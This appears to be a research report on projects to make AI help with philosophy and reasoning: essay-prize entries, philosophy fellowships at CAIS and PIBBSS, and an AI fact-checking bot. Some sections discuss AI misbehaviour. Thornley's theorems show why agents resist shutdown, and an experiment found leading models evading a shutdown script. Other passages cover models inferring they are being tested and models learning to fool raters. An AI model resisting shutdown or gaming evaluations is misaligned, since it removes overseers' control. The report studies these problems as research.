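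His example is the Go program AlphaGo. One of its neural networks, the policy network, was trained on vast numbers of games to pick out strong-looking moves immediately, and a separate search then explores where those moves might lead. Delaney says the policy network is the wise part, and that it can't explain its choices. People's explanations of their own intuitions aren't much better, since they tend to make up the reasons afterwards.

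Delaney wants early advanced AI to be more like Peter Singer, the philosopher who starts from common moral intuitions and openly works out what follows from them. An AI like the Dalai Lama would be full of insights whose origins nobody could check. Delaney worries about a period in which AI systems have better intuitions than people but nobody has good grounds for trusting them. During that period, people would supply the moral intuitions. He allows that humanity might hand decisions to an all-wise AI once people are very confident in the technology.

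Manley told readers of Laine's essay to read Delaney's as a counterweight. Nguyen liked how concise Delaney's essay was, but thought he should have asked what qualities the organisers found appealing in wisdom and whether AI could have them without being opaque. Chris Leong, another winner, commented that his own position was the exact opposite of Delaney's.

AlphaGo is an awkward example for Delaney, though. As he says himself, the search would be hopeless without the policy network, because there are too many possible games. A purely careful reasoner would have the same trouble with any large plan, for the reason Laine gives. AlphaGo suggests a division of labour in which intuition proposes options and checkable reasoning chooses among them. The useful question is then how much of the final decision people can inspect.

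Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel wrote about "cross-context deduction", the skill of combining scattered premises. They argued that LLMs can't do philosophy well without it, and suggested tests for it and training methods that might improve it. Nguyen thought the skill too dangerous to be worth training, but enjoyed the paper and admired its method of picking out a well-defined ability that philosophy needs and asking how to advance it.

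Manley doubted that the ability had much to do with philosophy. Philosophers can usually put an argument in either deductive or inductive form. The deductive version has shakier premises and the inductive version has a shakier conclusion, so deduction is not especially central to philosophy. He also noted that "context" had two senses in the paper. For people it meant roughly a field of inquiry, and for LLMs it meant the text the model has in front of it. A philosopher who combines ideas from biology and law crosses contexts in the first sense but not necessarily in the second.

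*Cross-context abduction*, a November 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, credits Popper and von Stengel and applies their idea to abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. A model with this ability can explain something by combining hints from many separate training documents. In the post's example, a model that has read a lot about how researchers test AI systems infers that its current conversation is a test. This makes Nguyen's worry concrete, because an ability that may help a model connect distant philosophical ideas could also help it work out when people are watching.

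### Leong's four ways to train an adviser

Leong's essay originally argued for one method. *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, the version he published after the judges' feedback, covers that method alongside three others.

- Imitation learning: the lab picks people it considers wise and trains a separate model to respond as each of them would.
- The direct approach: the lab trains one model on human examples of wise answers, then rewards answers that human raters think wise.
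- The principled approach: researchers work out what wisdom is and train a model to give advice according to those principles.
- The scattergun approach: a model chooses which items to show from a fixed stock of sayings and anecdotes, and leaves the user to make sense of them.

He scored them on several criteria, and warned that the scores were "essentially hot-takes".

| Approach | Potential power | Risk that the model learns to fool people | Coherence of the advice | Handling new situations |
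|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Depends on whom the lab can get | Lower | Probably good | Probably very good |
| Direct | High | High | Quite poor | Debatable |
| Principled | High if finished, much less if not | Lower than direct, still a worry | Best, if finished | Best if finished, otherwise large blind spots |
| Scattergun | Weak | Limited | Poor | Rather poor |

Most of the argument rests on the column about fooling people. A model rewarded for sounding wise will learn to sound wise, and raters can't easily catch it, because it may take years and many different situations to find out whether advice was good. Questions about wisdom are also especially likely to reveal what the questioner already thinks, so the model learns to agree. Raters can also be too generous. In Leong's example, Adam rates an ambiguous answer as wise because he reads it one way, then Bob reads it in another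 reasonable way and does something very unwise.

When a lab trains a model to imitate a person, it checks whether that person would say something, which is much easier to test than whether the statement is wise. The lab can ask the person, or hold back some of their writings and see whether the model predicts them. Living subjects can also spell out reasoning they'd normally skip and answer the questions the model is least certain about. Users who consult several simulated advisers will see them disagree, so they may trust each one less blindly. Keeping the advisers separate also keeps each person's outlook intact. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but a mixture of the two could be worse than either.

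Nguyen found the overview more useful than the case for imitation, which didn't convince her. One problem with that case is that a perfect simulation of somebody is only as wise as that person. The easy test is easy because it leaves out the hard part, which is deciding who is wise. Leong accepts this and says the same choice is hidden in the direct approach's selection of raters. That's fair, but imitation only makes the problem more visible and brings the lab no closer to solving it. He also hopes the first people chosen will point out others the lab has missed, which works only if those first choices are good.

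Saad nominated the entry for a top prize. He said he'd especially like to see more work that, like this entry, weighs rival approaches and their obstacles.

The rest of the original entry became Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, which adapts the idea of an intelligence explosion to wisdom. In a wisdom explosion, a system gets wiser and uses the extra wisdom to get wiser still. The system needn't be one AI, and Leong prefers a group of organisations in which people and AI systems improve each other's judgement.

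He thinks this would be much safer than racing for intelligence. He argues that capabilities leak through open publication and spying, and that reckless groups then gain most because careful ones spend time working out what to do. Wisdom is less attractive to reckless groups. They would also find it harder to produce, since the process depends on their own judgement, and if they did acquire it they might see their folly and stop. Wise people don't all have extraordinary brainpower, so relatively weak AI models might be enough.

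That last claim matters for whether funding this area just makes AI more capable. If Leong is right, funders could make AI systems wiser without making them more intelligent, as the case for differential technological development requires. He admitted in a footnote that OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computing time on them, made his claim less likely to be true.

The two essays are hard to reconcile. An explosion needs a quick way to tell whether the latest change was an improvement, and mathematics and programming provide one because a computer can check the answers. Leong concedes that intelligence is easier to train for this reason, and says only that one has to be more careful with wisdom. But in his overview he writes that wisdom typically shows itself over long periods and in many kinds of situation. A loop that has to wait years for each result won't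 produce an explosion. He might reply that imitation supplies the quick test, but imitation measures resemblance to people who are already wise, so it can't evaluate a system that has surpassed them.

### Datasets, maps and networks

Gabriel Recchia, whose entry won the fourth of the top prizes, asked whether people should simply build more datasets. He wanted examples that exercise skills needed for wisdom: spotting errors, noticing when small errors pile up, breaking a task into parts, and recognising misleading statements. Developers could train models on them or use them as prompts. He connected this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check unaided. Building the datasets doesn't require access to secret models or a large budget, and philosophers could do some of it.

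Nguyen agreed with the direction but noted that Recchia hadn't shown that wisdom improves with more examples, and that whoever took up the plan would have to decide almost from scratch what to put in the data. Both complaints are reasonable, and building one of the datasets would do much to answer them. Saad said the area currently needs more sensible, straightforward proposals like this one, ahead of attempts at theoretical insight.

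The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed an AI tool that would read every paper in PhilPapers, the main index of academic philosophy, and map each one by what it contributes and whom it responds to. The map would show the main disagreements in a debate and which objections nobody has answered. Philosophers could then earn credit for filling real gaps rather than for getting papers past referees. Chappell would combine the map with a system in which people publish papers first and reviewers sort them afterwards.

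Maximilian Noichl built a small version of Chappell's plan, apparently without knowing of it. His pilot study used automated tools to map part of the literature on the philosophy of AI. His essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, is sceptical about AI philosophers. The LLMs of the day restated classic arguments unevenly, and they played passable chess but failed at noughts and crosses. He therefore looked for the least that AI could do for philosophy, and settled on sorting and connecting texts, which is moderately difficult language work.

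Saad, who had wanted to see somebody automate something philosophical, treated the pilot as a proof of concept for Chappell's map. Nguyen liked both but didn't think Chappell's was especially relevant to making advanced AI go well. Her doubt is reasonable if the map serves only academic philosophers. It is a stronger objection to the plan than to the software, which could also map the arguments about whether AI systems are conscious.

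In his entry on beliefs in general, Paal Fredrik Kvarberg argued that AI could automate much of the tedious work of building Bayesian networks, including linking evidence to the claims it supports. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each claim has a probability and arrows show how claims bear on one another. Suppose a minister is 60% sure that a new reactor design is safe, and thinks the project is 90% likely to succeed if it is and 20% likely if it isn't. The network gives a 62% chance of success. If a bad test result cuts the minister's confidence in the design's safety to 30%, the chance of success drops to 41%, and anyone can trace the change back to the test. The finished engine would let a user ask how well the evidence supports each premise of an argument.

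He had already built prototypes and run experiments with them. Nguyen praised that but remained sceptical that the tool would matter much. The arithmetic is correct, but the difficulty is probably that somebody has to supply the 90% and the 20%, and for unverifiable questions there is no track record to take them from.

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley looked at governments, which have been slow to adopt AI partly because they doubt its reliability. They assumed that developers will gradually fix obvious faults, such as invented facts, bias and models that misreport their own reasoning, and asked what would make the resulting systems good advisers. Their main answer is that an adviser should respond both to the question an official asks and to the one the official should have asked. Institutions like RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, would start with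 systems that summarise and clarify what experts think. Later systems would guide experts' discussions, and might eventually conduct most of the discussion themselves.

Nguyen thought they had picked a very important area but hadn't said anything very new, or anything concrete enough to help a group get started. Manley cited their systems as reasoning support that needs no wisdom of its own, which is true of the first stage. But by the last stage, the officials have no human experts to compare the AI with, and the AI does much of people's reasoning for them because it chooses the questions as well as answering them. The change is gradual, and there is no particular step at which someone would notice it.

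Of the other four winners, Jordan Arel proposed a research organisation that automates its own work step by step, which Nguyen thought reasonable but vague. Jimmy Alfonso Licon argued that philosophers who care about truth should help to build artificial philosophers. Nguyen thought his piece well written but familiar to anybody who knew of the competition. Jacob Sparks wrote on why machines that make moral judgements are hard to build. Nguyen strongly disagreed with his suggestion that reinforcement learning suits moral reasoning better than training on examples, and he softened it. Maria Avramidou used examples from evolution to dispute the view that selection will make AI selfish, but she didn't persuade Nguyen that the evolutionary arguments have any bearing on AI.

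### After the prizes

Among the winners, Leong has the clearest follow-up work. When the results came out, he was already recruiting for a project on wise AI at AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteers join small research teams. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, the camp ran from January to April 2025. His team included Chris Cooper, Matt Hampton and Richard Kroon. That summer he was a fellow at ERA, an AI safety research program, and ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists his project as "The Case for Wise AI Advisors". He also started *Wise AI Wednesdays*, a weekly series of posts by him and his teammates. One camp member published *Beyond intelligence* (2025), which argues for artificial wisdom as a way of looking at AI systems.

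So two other programs supported the work, and it spread to people who hadn't entered the competition. The prize may not have caused much of this. Leong's winning essays already refer to a series of at least seven further posts he planned, and he had spent years organising AI safety groups in Australia and New Zealand. But the ERA page describes wise advisers as a recent change of focus, and the competition is the first item it mentions after that.

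He stopped treating imitation as the one right method and came to favour trying many. He had expected to spend a lot of effort persuading funders but found them more willing than he'd thought, and gave the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship as an example. He decided that theory and building should proceed together, since people who wait for the theory to be finished tend to miss practical problems that could make the whole idea fail. He also moved part of his time from research to recruiting others.

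It's harder to say whether the ideas got better. Nguyen had warned Leong that bullet points hide gaps in an argument, which a writer notices only when trying to write it out. A year later Leong said he was more willing to defend bulleted lists, because they get information out quickly. He also argued that a new field should explore first and leave heavy criticism for later. That's a defensible way to start a field, but it postpones what Andreas Stuhlmüller had asked for, which was to take an existing essay and add what it lacked.

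Recchia came closer to that in 2025, when he and several colleagues released *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of long worked answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts had either confirmed each answer or marked where the reasoning went wrong. Leading models varied widely in how well they found the flaws, and human experts beat the best model on some tasks. Because the models' scores differ, researchers can have a weaker model check a stronger one and test whether a proposed method of oversight helps. Models have improved a great deal since, so the experts may well have lost their lead.

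This is one of the skills Recchia had listed, in a form other people can use. It doesn't settle Nguyen's first question, because finding an error in a medical answer with a known solution may have little to do with noticing that a whole plan is misconceived. The prize probably had limited influence here too. AI Impacts noted that the revised essay already linked to a practical dataset project, so work of this kind was under way before he had the money.

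After the wisdom essays, Laine turned to power and economics. His profile, under the name L Rudolf L, shows a review of a book on strategy, then a post arguing that capital will matter more than ever once AI matches human abilities, and then a series called *The Intelligence Curse*. The interest may have carried over from his second wisdom essay, which asked how AI would shift the balance between small groups and large organisations, but he seems not to have developed the theory of wisdom further.

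There is no follow-up to report for the other winners, including Ruthenis, Chappell, Noichl and Kvarberg, but that is poor evidence that they stopped. A philosopher may spend two years turning an essay into an article, and a prototype can continue as part of a project with another name. People were still finding some of the essays in April 2026, when a post called *Beyond Human Wisdom* linked to Delaney's.

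## Fellowships that bring philosophers into AI safety

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) paid about a dozen philosophers in advance to spend seven months on AI safety, unlike an essay prize, which pays people after they have done the work and gives most entrants nothing. CAIS didn't ask the philosophers to automate anything, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI that does philosophy.

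### What CAIS offered

The Center for AI Safety hired philosophers, according to its *About Us* page, because the concepts of AI safety, like those of most young fields, were still vague, and philosophers have practice at making vague concepts precise. Edson and colleagues advertised the fellowship to PhD students and postdocs, and offered to cover student fees and housing on top of the $60,000. Fellows had to work full-time and do any unrelated research in their free time. They also included Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at Australian Catholic University, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark.

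CAIS lists thirteen guest speakers. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Shelly Kagan, Lara Buchak and Hilary Greaves, and four were AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

Halfway through, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, to attract criticism. The collection was titled *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson proposed building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. In *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, Goldstein looked for agents that would let people change their goals. In *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, D'Alessandro (2023) asked whether an AI that follows moral rules, instead of adding up consequences, would be less dangerous. The drafts reached technical researchers within about five months of the fellowship's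 start, whereas philosophers usually wait months for comments from two or three anonymous referees.

### Eighteen papers, or twenty-one

The Center for AI Safety's program page credits the fellows with 18 original papers, "soon to be published". The center's year-end newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), reports 21, along with two books and three workshops at philosophy conferences. The news list on the program page names 13 papers, five fewer than the page's total and eight fewer than the newsletter's.

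Other researchers have cited some of the thirteen. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) cites work by at least six of the fellows, mostly while arguing that the case for existential risk needs more support than it has. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, cites two of the 2023 drafts when discussing which moral theory an AI should follow.

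| Paper | In 2023 | Later journal or use |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley, *There Are No Coherence Theorems* | Draft, February | None named |
| Goldstein, *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* | Draft, May | None named |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, *The Polarity Problem* | Draft, May | None named |
| D'Alessandro, *Is Deontological AI Safe?* | Draft, May | In the Global Priorities Institute's agenda |
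| Goldstein and Robinson, *Shutdown-Seeking AI* | Draft, May | *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 |
| Gallow, *Instrumental Convergence?* | Draft, June | Thorstad cites Gallow's work, dated 2025 |
| Harding, D'Alessandro and others, *AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants* | *AI & Society*, June | |
| Barrington, *Absolutist AI* | Draft, July | In the Global Priorities Institute's agenda |
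| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* | *AI & Society*, August | |
| Sharadin, *Predicting and Preferring* | *Inquiry*, August | |
| Park, Goldstein and others, *AI Deception* | Draft, August | Thorstad cites it, dated 2024 |
| Harding, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* | *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, October | |
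| Thornley, *The Shutdown Problem* | Draft, October | *Philosophical Studies* |

Six of the thirteen certainly reached journals, and the later dates on the work by Gallow and Park suggest that theirs did too. The real number is probably higher, because authors often retitle drafts before publication.

### What a paper cost

Open Philanthropy recommended the $1,433,000 grant that funded the fellowship. That is about $80,000 per paper for eighteen papers, or $68,000 for 21. Both figures are upper limits, because the grant also paid for the robustness workshop and for prizes in safety competitions at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The twelve stipends of $60,000 total $720,000, about half the grant, or $40,000 per paper for eighteen papers. If only the six papers with a known journal are counted, the full grant comes to about $239,000 per paper.

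The figures leave out some costs, including any CAIS money from outside this grant and the months fellows spent on revisions after August, while universities paid their salaries. They also leave out the work of coauthors such as Pamela Robinson, who wrote *Shutdown-Seeking AI* with Goldstein and held a research post at the Australian National University. But they leave out some benefits too, including workshops, newspaper articles and anything the fellows wrote later because of what they had learned.

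The most important omission is what the fellows would have written without the fellowship. Philosophers at universities produce papers without special grants. Philosophy journals are slow, so Sharadin's and Harding's articles, which came out by October 2023, were probably under way before the fellowship began. Both may be good papers, but it would be odd to credit the $1.4 million with their full value.

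### The special issue and the Hong Kong workshop

Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, called for papers for an issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, due by 1 November 2023, and received more than thirty. The result seems to be the journal's July 2025 issue, published twenty months after the deadline. Digitale Bibliotheek, a Dutch library catalogue, lists 22 items in it. Most of the listed authors were not fellows, and some are critics of the field. For example, in *AI safety* (2025), Herman Cappelen and his coauthors argue that if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, some safety measures could make that failure worse. Papers by sceptics are a better sign that a subject has become established in philosophy than papers by people on a stipend.

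The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong, where the fellow Nathaniel Sharadin works, held a workshop on 14 and 15 March 2024 for computer scientists and philosophers. AI&H's *AI Benchmarking Workshop* page lists the workshop's questions as what benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are, what they should be, and what they are for. One of the things Bradford Saad, a judge of the 2024 essay competition, most wanted was a test of philosophical reasoning, and anyone who builds one will need to answer these questions. CAIS also reports that fellows received $50,000 for a workshop to connect technical and conceptual researchers, but does not say whether it was the Hong Kong one.

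### The shutdown problem, from theorem to training

One of these drafts became Elliott Thornley's paper *The Shutdown Problem*. Thornley wants an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get it pressed. It expects to achieve 8 units of its goal if it stays on and 3 if it is off. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, so it expects 5.5 units. If it interferes and cuts the chance to 10%, it expects 7.5. An agent that maximises expected results will therefore interfere. The First Theorem extends this to any agent that meets a few mild conditions. Such an agent will try to stop people pressing the button if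 it prefers to stay on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers to be off. One condition is that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

An agent without any such preference would be safe. According to the Second Theorem, useful agents will rarely be like that, because they notice small differences. If an agent values being on and being off exactly equally, any slight improvement to either one creates a preference. According to the Third Theorem, an agent that cares about the future will accept a loss now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept. If interfering reduces its payoff by one unit whatever happens, leaving it with 7 if it stays on and 2 if it doesn't, its expected payoff is 6.5, which is still higher than the 5.5 it expects without interfering.

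Thornley stated the conditions exactly because a safe agent has to break at least one of them, so each is a possible place to look for a solution. At first he found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to break. He later settled on completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often break it. Someone torn between law and music usually stays torn when the law firm offers another $50, whereas someone exactly indifferent would then choose law.

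Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but not between lives of different lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent adds up how well it would do at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is, so it acts as if it could not change when it is shut down. In one example, leaving the shutdown button alone scores 3 + 8 = 11 and interfering with it scores 2 + 7 = 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

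Thornley (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested the idea with coauthors on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, moved on to more capable agents and a language model. The agent plays many rounds of the same game, and in each one it can press a button that delays its shutdown. For collecting a coin of value c it receives

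r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the round, a is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most that it could collect in a life of that length, and λ is a number below 1, here 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in rounds one and two. In round three the exponent is 1 for the long life and −1 for the short one, so equally good play earns 0.9 times the basic reward if it goes long and 1.11 times if it goes short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

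The training worked on grids the agents had never seen. The agents collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 11% to 18% more than agents trained in the ordinary way, and scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing lengths at random. The language model scored 1.0 and 0.96, but on a much easier task, a multiple-choice question about what to do in such a grid.

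Thorstad has two objections. The first is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog prefers to eat something foul it found on a walk, but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, an agent that is urgently asked to shut down learns that carrying on may be disastrous, and if it cares even a little about what people want, it won't be indifferent to defying them. Thornley had argued that people may fail to build agents that always do what they want. Thorstad replies that this falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

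He's right that the theorem alone doesn't show that future agents will be dangerous. A designer might still want an agent that is safe even if it turns out not to care about people, and Thornley's proposal is meant for that case.

The second objection is about how much the agent gives up. An agent that picks the length of its life at random will sometimes pick the short one, even when the long one would earn it far more. Thorstad can make the average loss as large as he likes by putting more coins beyond the button. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They say that an agent scoring best on the ordinary measure would have to prefer longer lives, which makes agents liable to resist shutdown. The remaining disagreement is about how likely resistance is and whether preventing it is worth the loss.

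Other researchers have adopted Thornley's framing of the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same three requirements and, as its title suggests, also turns to incomplete preferences. The rival proposal from the fellowship, which Goldstein and Robinson published in *Philosophical Studies* as *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), has had less experimental follow-up. Cullen and colleagues did not include it when they listed the approaches to shutdown that have experimental support.

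### Agents that keep their beliefs in plain words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worked on language agents, which the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page describes as agents that act on something like beliefs and desires and use an LLM to help them reason. Each agent keeps notes in ordinary English on its observations, goals and plans, and repeatedly prompts the LLM for its next action. They argued that such agents make it less likely that people lose control of AI, because someone can give the agent a goal by writing it down, instead of hoping that training has instilled it, and can read the notes to see why the agent acted.

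In a later experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. The three most capable models got round the script in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then got three leading models to stop resisting by explaining how to comply. The models did respond strongly to plain instructions, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would have hoped. But no one had written "avoid being shut down" among their goals, so reading the written goals would not have predicted the behaviour.

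The Center for AI Safety's page on Cameron Kirk-Giannini lists AI wellbeing as another focus of his fellowship work. In July 2023 he and Goldstein published *A Case for AI Wellbeing* on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. They argue that if an agent has desires, and satisfying desires is part of faring well, then the agent can fare well or badly, whether or not anybody is sure that it feels anything. Thornley, whose project would make agents easy to shut down, cites the pair in a footnote about the ethics of doing so. Their argument raises the question of whether shutdown would always be harmless.

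### Where the fellows are now

According to Thornley's profile from just after the fellowship, he had so far worked mostly on the moral importance of future generations and would now work mostly on AI. He went to the Global Priorities Institute, and the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* page lists him at MIT. In 2026 he was still publishing on how to train safer agents. His is the clearest change of direction in the group, though not a large one, since he was already worried about the long-term future.

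Goldstein is now at the University of Hong Kong, and another fellow, Frank Hong, is heading there for a postdoc, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Frank Hong* page. In *AI Survival Stories* (December 2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to critics of their article on existential risk. Kirk-Giannini has gone on writing with other fellows. He and Jacqueline Harding wrote *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. He and D'Alessandro wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of approaches to safety for *Philosophy Compass*, which publishes introductory overviews for philosophers.

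At least five fellows stayed in academic philosophy, and most of them kept working on AI. Their continued work is better evidence than the paper count, because they were no longer being paid $60,000 to do it.

CAIS had told applicants that it would be excited to run the program again the following year if all went well. Its page still lists only the 2023 cohort and says that applications are closed, with no explanation. Another organisation, the Future Impact Group (FIG), runs the nearest successor. According to FIG's *Our Fellowship* page, associates work remotely for five to ten hours a week over twelve weeks, under experienced project leads, including Thornley. In spring 2025 FIG had a strand called "Philosophy for Safe AI", for postgraduates in philosophy and computer science. FIG's fellowship takes far less of participants' time than the CAIS fellowship did, so each participant is unlikely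 to produce as much.

### PIBBSS and its stated failures

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits more widely. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and philosophy with mentors who work on AI alignment. In 2022 it chose 20 fellows, about five of them philosophers, from 121 applicants. It paid them $3,000 a month for three months, while CAIS fellows received nearly three times as much per month.

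In published accounts, its organisers judged that six to ten of the 2022 fellows made interesting progress and that the program made a real difference to twelve, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. The failures they listed included producing too little research that others could read by the end of the summer. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. CAIS, by contrast, counted papers as its main result. These results roughly fit the length of each program, since seven months is long enough to draft a paper and three months often isn't.

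The second failure is more relevant to philosophers. About half of the projects on the theory of agents, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum, because they dealt with questions like those in the fellows' own disciplines. Projects on systems built with today's machine-learning methods did worse, and the ones that succeeded were mostly by people who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS said it hadn't been able to teach the other fellows enough machine learning. Thornley's work fits the pattern, since he proved the theorems alone but had several coauthors for the training experiments. His paper had said philosophers would need coauthors for such work.

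The program changed the next summer, according to *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024). The 18 fellows of 2023 had about three more years of research experience on average than the 2022 fellows. They lived and worked together in Prague for six weeks, had to submit reports at the start, middle and end, and presented their projects at a closing symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The organisers thought the research was much better and the fellows were more committed to AI safety afterwards. One fellow, an assistant professor of law, moved into AI alignment and published a proposal to make developers liable for the risk of catastrophe. Another submitted no written work. The program still attracted few people who study social systems, a gap the organisers had also reported in 2022.

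These are the organisers' own assessments, and after the first summer they were applying for money to run the program again. Even so, PIBBSS publicly estimated how many fellows it had influenced, which CAIS never did. It also repeated the program and changed it in response to what had gone wrong.

### From people who do philosophy to AI that does it

When CAIS announced its fellowship, Wei Dai, later named as a judge for the essay competition, commented with a wish list for the fellows. At the top was metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. A theory of how philosophy makes progress would have been the fellows' most direct contribution to automating it. CAIS said it would look at his suggestions, but judging by their titles, none of the thirteen listed papers is about metaphilosophy.

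The fellowships did produce a record of how fast good philosophers work when paid. That speed matters if aligning AI is partly a philosophical problem, as Joe Carlsmith suggests it may be in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Thirty months passed between Thornley's draft of the theorems and the first training of a language model on his proposal, and two months later Thorstad was still disputing whether the theorems describe the agents people should worry about. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years could take this as a reason to automate some of the work. Others could reasonably say that hiring forty philosophers instead of twelve would be a safer way to speed it up.

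The record also suggests that proofs and experiments would be the easiest parts to automate. A computer can check a proof, and researchers can test whether a trained agent leaves the shutdown button alone. But Thornley also had to choose conditions worth proving something about, and Thorstad had to notice that the theorem left out the request to shut down. No proof or experiment settles whether that omission matters.

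A researcher could use the papers to test this by giving Thornley's 2023 draft to a model whose training data ended before June 2026, asking for the strongest objections, and checking whether it came up with Thorstad's. Repeating this with several of the fellows' papers and their published critics would be a small test of whether a model can find the objections that people found. A human would still have to judge whether a new objection was good.

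So far, the fellowship's clearest link to AI that does philosophy is that Thornley and guest lecturer Greaves are both involved in the 2026 contest for essays written mostly by AI.

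## The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship on AI for human reasoning

From July to October 2025, FLF paid people to spend twelve weeks building AI tools. Fellows received $25,000 to $50,000 each and could work in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

In its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) described the program as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows would first explore which uses of AI might help people understand complicated situations and act together, then draw up roadmaps and build prototypes, and finally present their work to possible funders, including FLF. FLF also said it might keep supporting some projects or help fellows start organisations.

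FLF thought the work "could be decisive in averting existential risk", whether powerful AI arrives gradually or suddenly. It reasoned that companies and governments have less reason to race each other if they can see what is going on and coordinate. Better coordination would also make it harder for a small, self-interested group to take advantage of everyone else.

For a prototype to help avert a catastrophe, though, it has to work, the right people have to use it, and it has to change what they decide. Twelve weeks is long enough to test whether it works and perhaps to begin testing whether the right people will use it. The point about small groups also has a problem, because software that helps a thousand citizens agree on a plan would probably also help ten conspirators, who are easier to organise.

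One wiki counts 30 fellows and more than 25 projects. FLF's announcement came out before anyone had applied, so it can't be used to check those numbers. If the wiki is right, the stipends totaled between $750,000 and $1.5 million, or at most $30,000 to $60,000 per project. CAIS spent about $40,000 in stipends per paper. The FLF figures exclude the office, staff, mentors and any later payments to projects. FLF paid its fellows more per month, roughly $9,000 to $18,000 each, compared with $8,600 at CAIS.

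### An AI that writes fact-checks for people to vote on

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. On 2 September 2025, about halfway through the fellowship, X also let AI systems start writing notes. Nathan Young, one of the fellows, reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his bot had written the first AI note to win approval.

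The bot starts when enough users ask for a note on a post. It sends the post to Perplexity, an AI search service, which searches the web and returns a summary with citations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, drafts a note from that summary. The bot then opens the web page cited in the draft and checks that its text supports the note, because language models often invent links. Finally, filters drop the note if the original post was sarcastic, or if the correction is trivial or is a claim that something didn't happen. Young added the filter for denials because the model tended to deny things based on only a small sample of the news.

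His instructions to the model show how to write carefully. If a post says that Donald Trump hasn't been seen for days and may be dead, the model shouldn't call this false, because the news may have changed. It should write that Trump went golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters, and link to the report.

Humans alone decide whether a note appears, and a simple majority isn't enough. X's algorithm models the rating r that user u gives to note n, on a scale from 0 to 1, in roughly this way:

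r = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generous the user tends to be, f(u) is the user's viewpoint and f(n) is the note's slant. What is left over, i(n), is the note's helpfulness to people regardless of viewpoint, and X displays a note when i(n) passes a threshold. Take two equally generous users with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and an average rating of 0.5. If one rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, slant explains everything, so i(n) is 0 and the note stays hidden. If both rate it 0.9, slant explains nothing and i(n) is 0.4. (The real algorithm also pulls i(n) towards zero for notes with few ratings.)

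People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, but Young called the bot "mediocre". X was sending it only a very small fraction of eligible posts. Young reported no success rate, so the best evidence on the quality of such notes comes from other people's bots.

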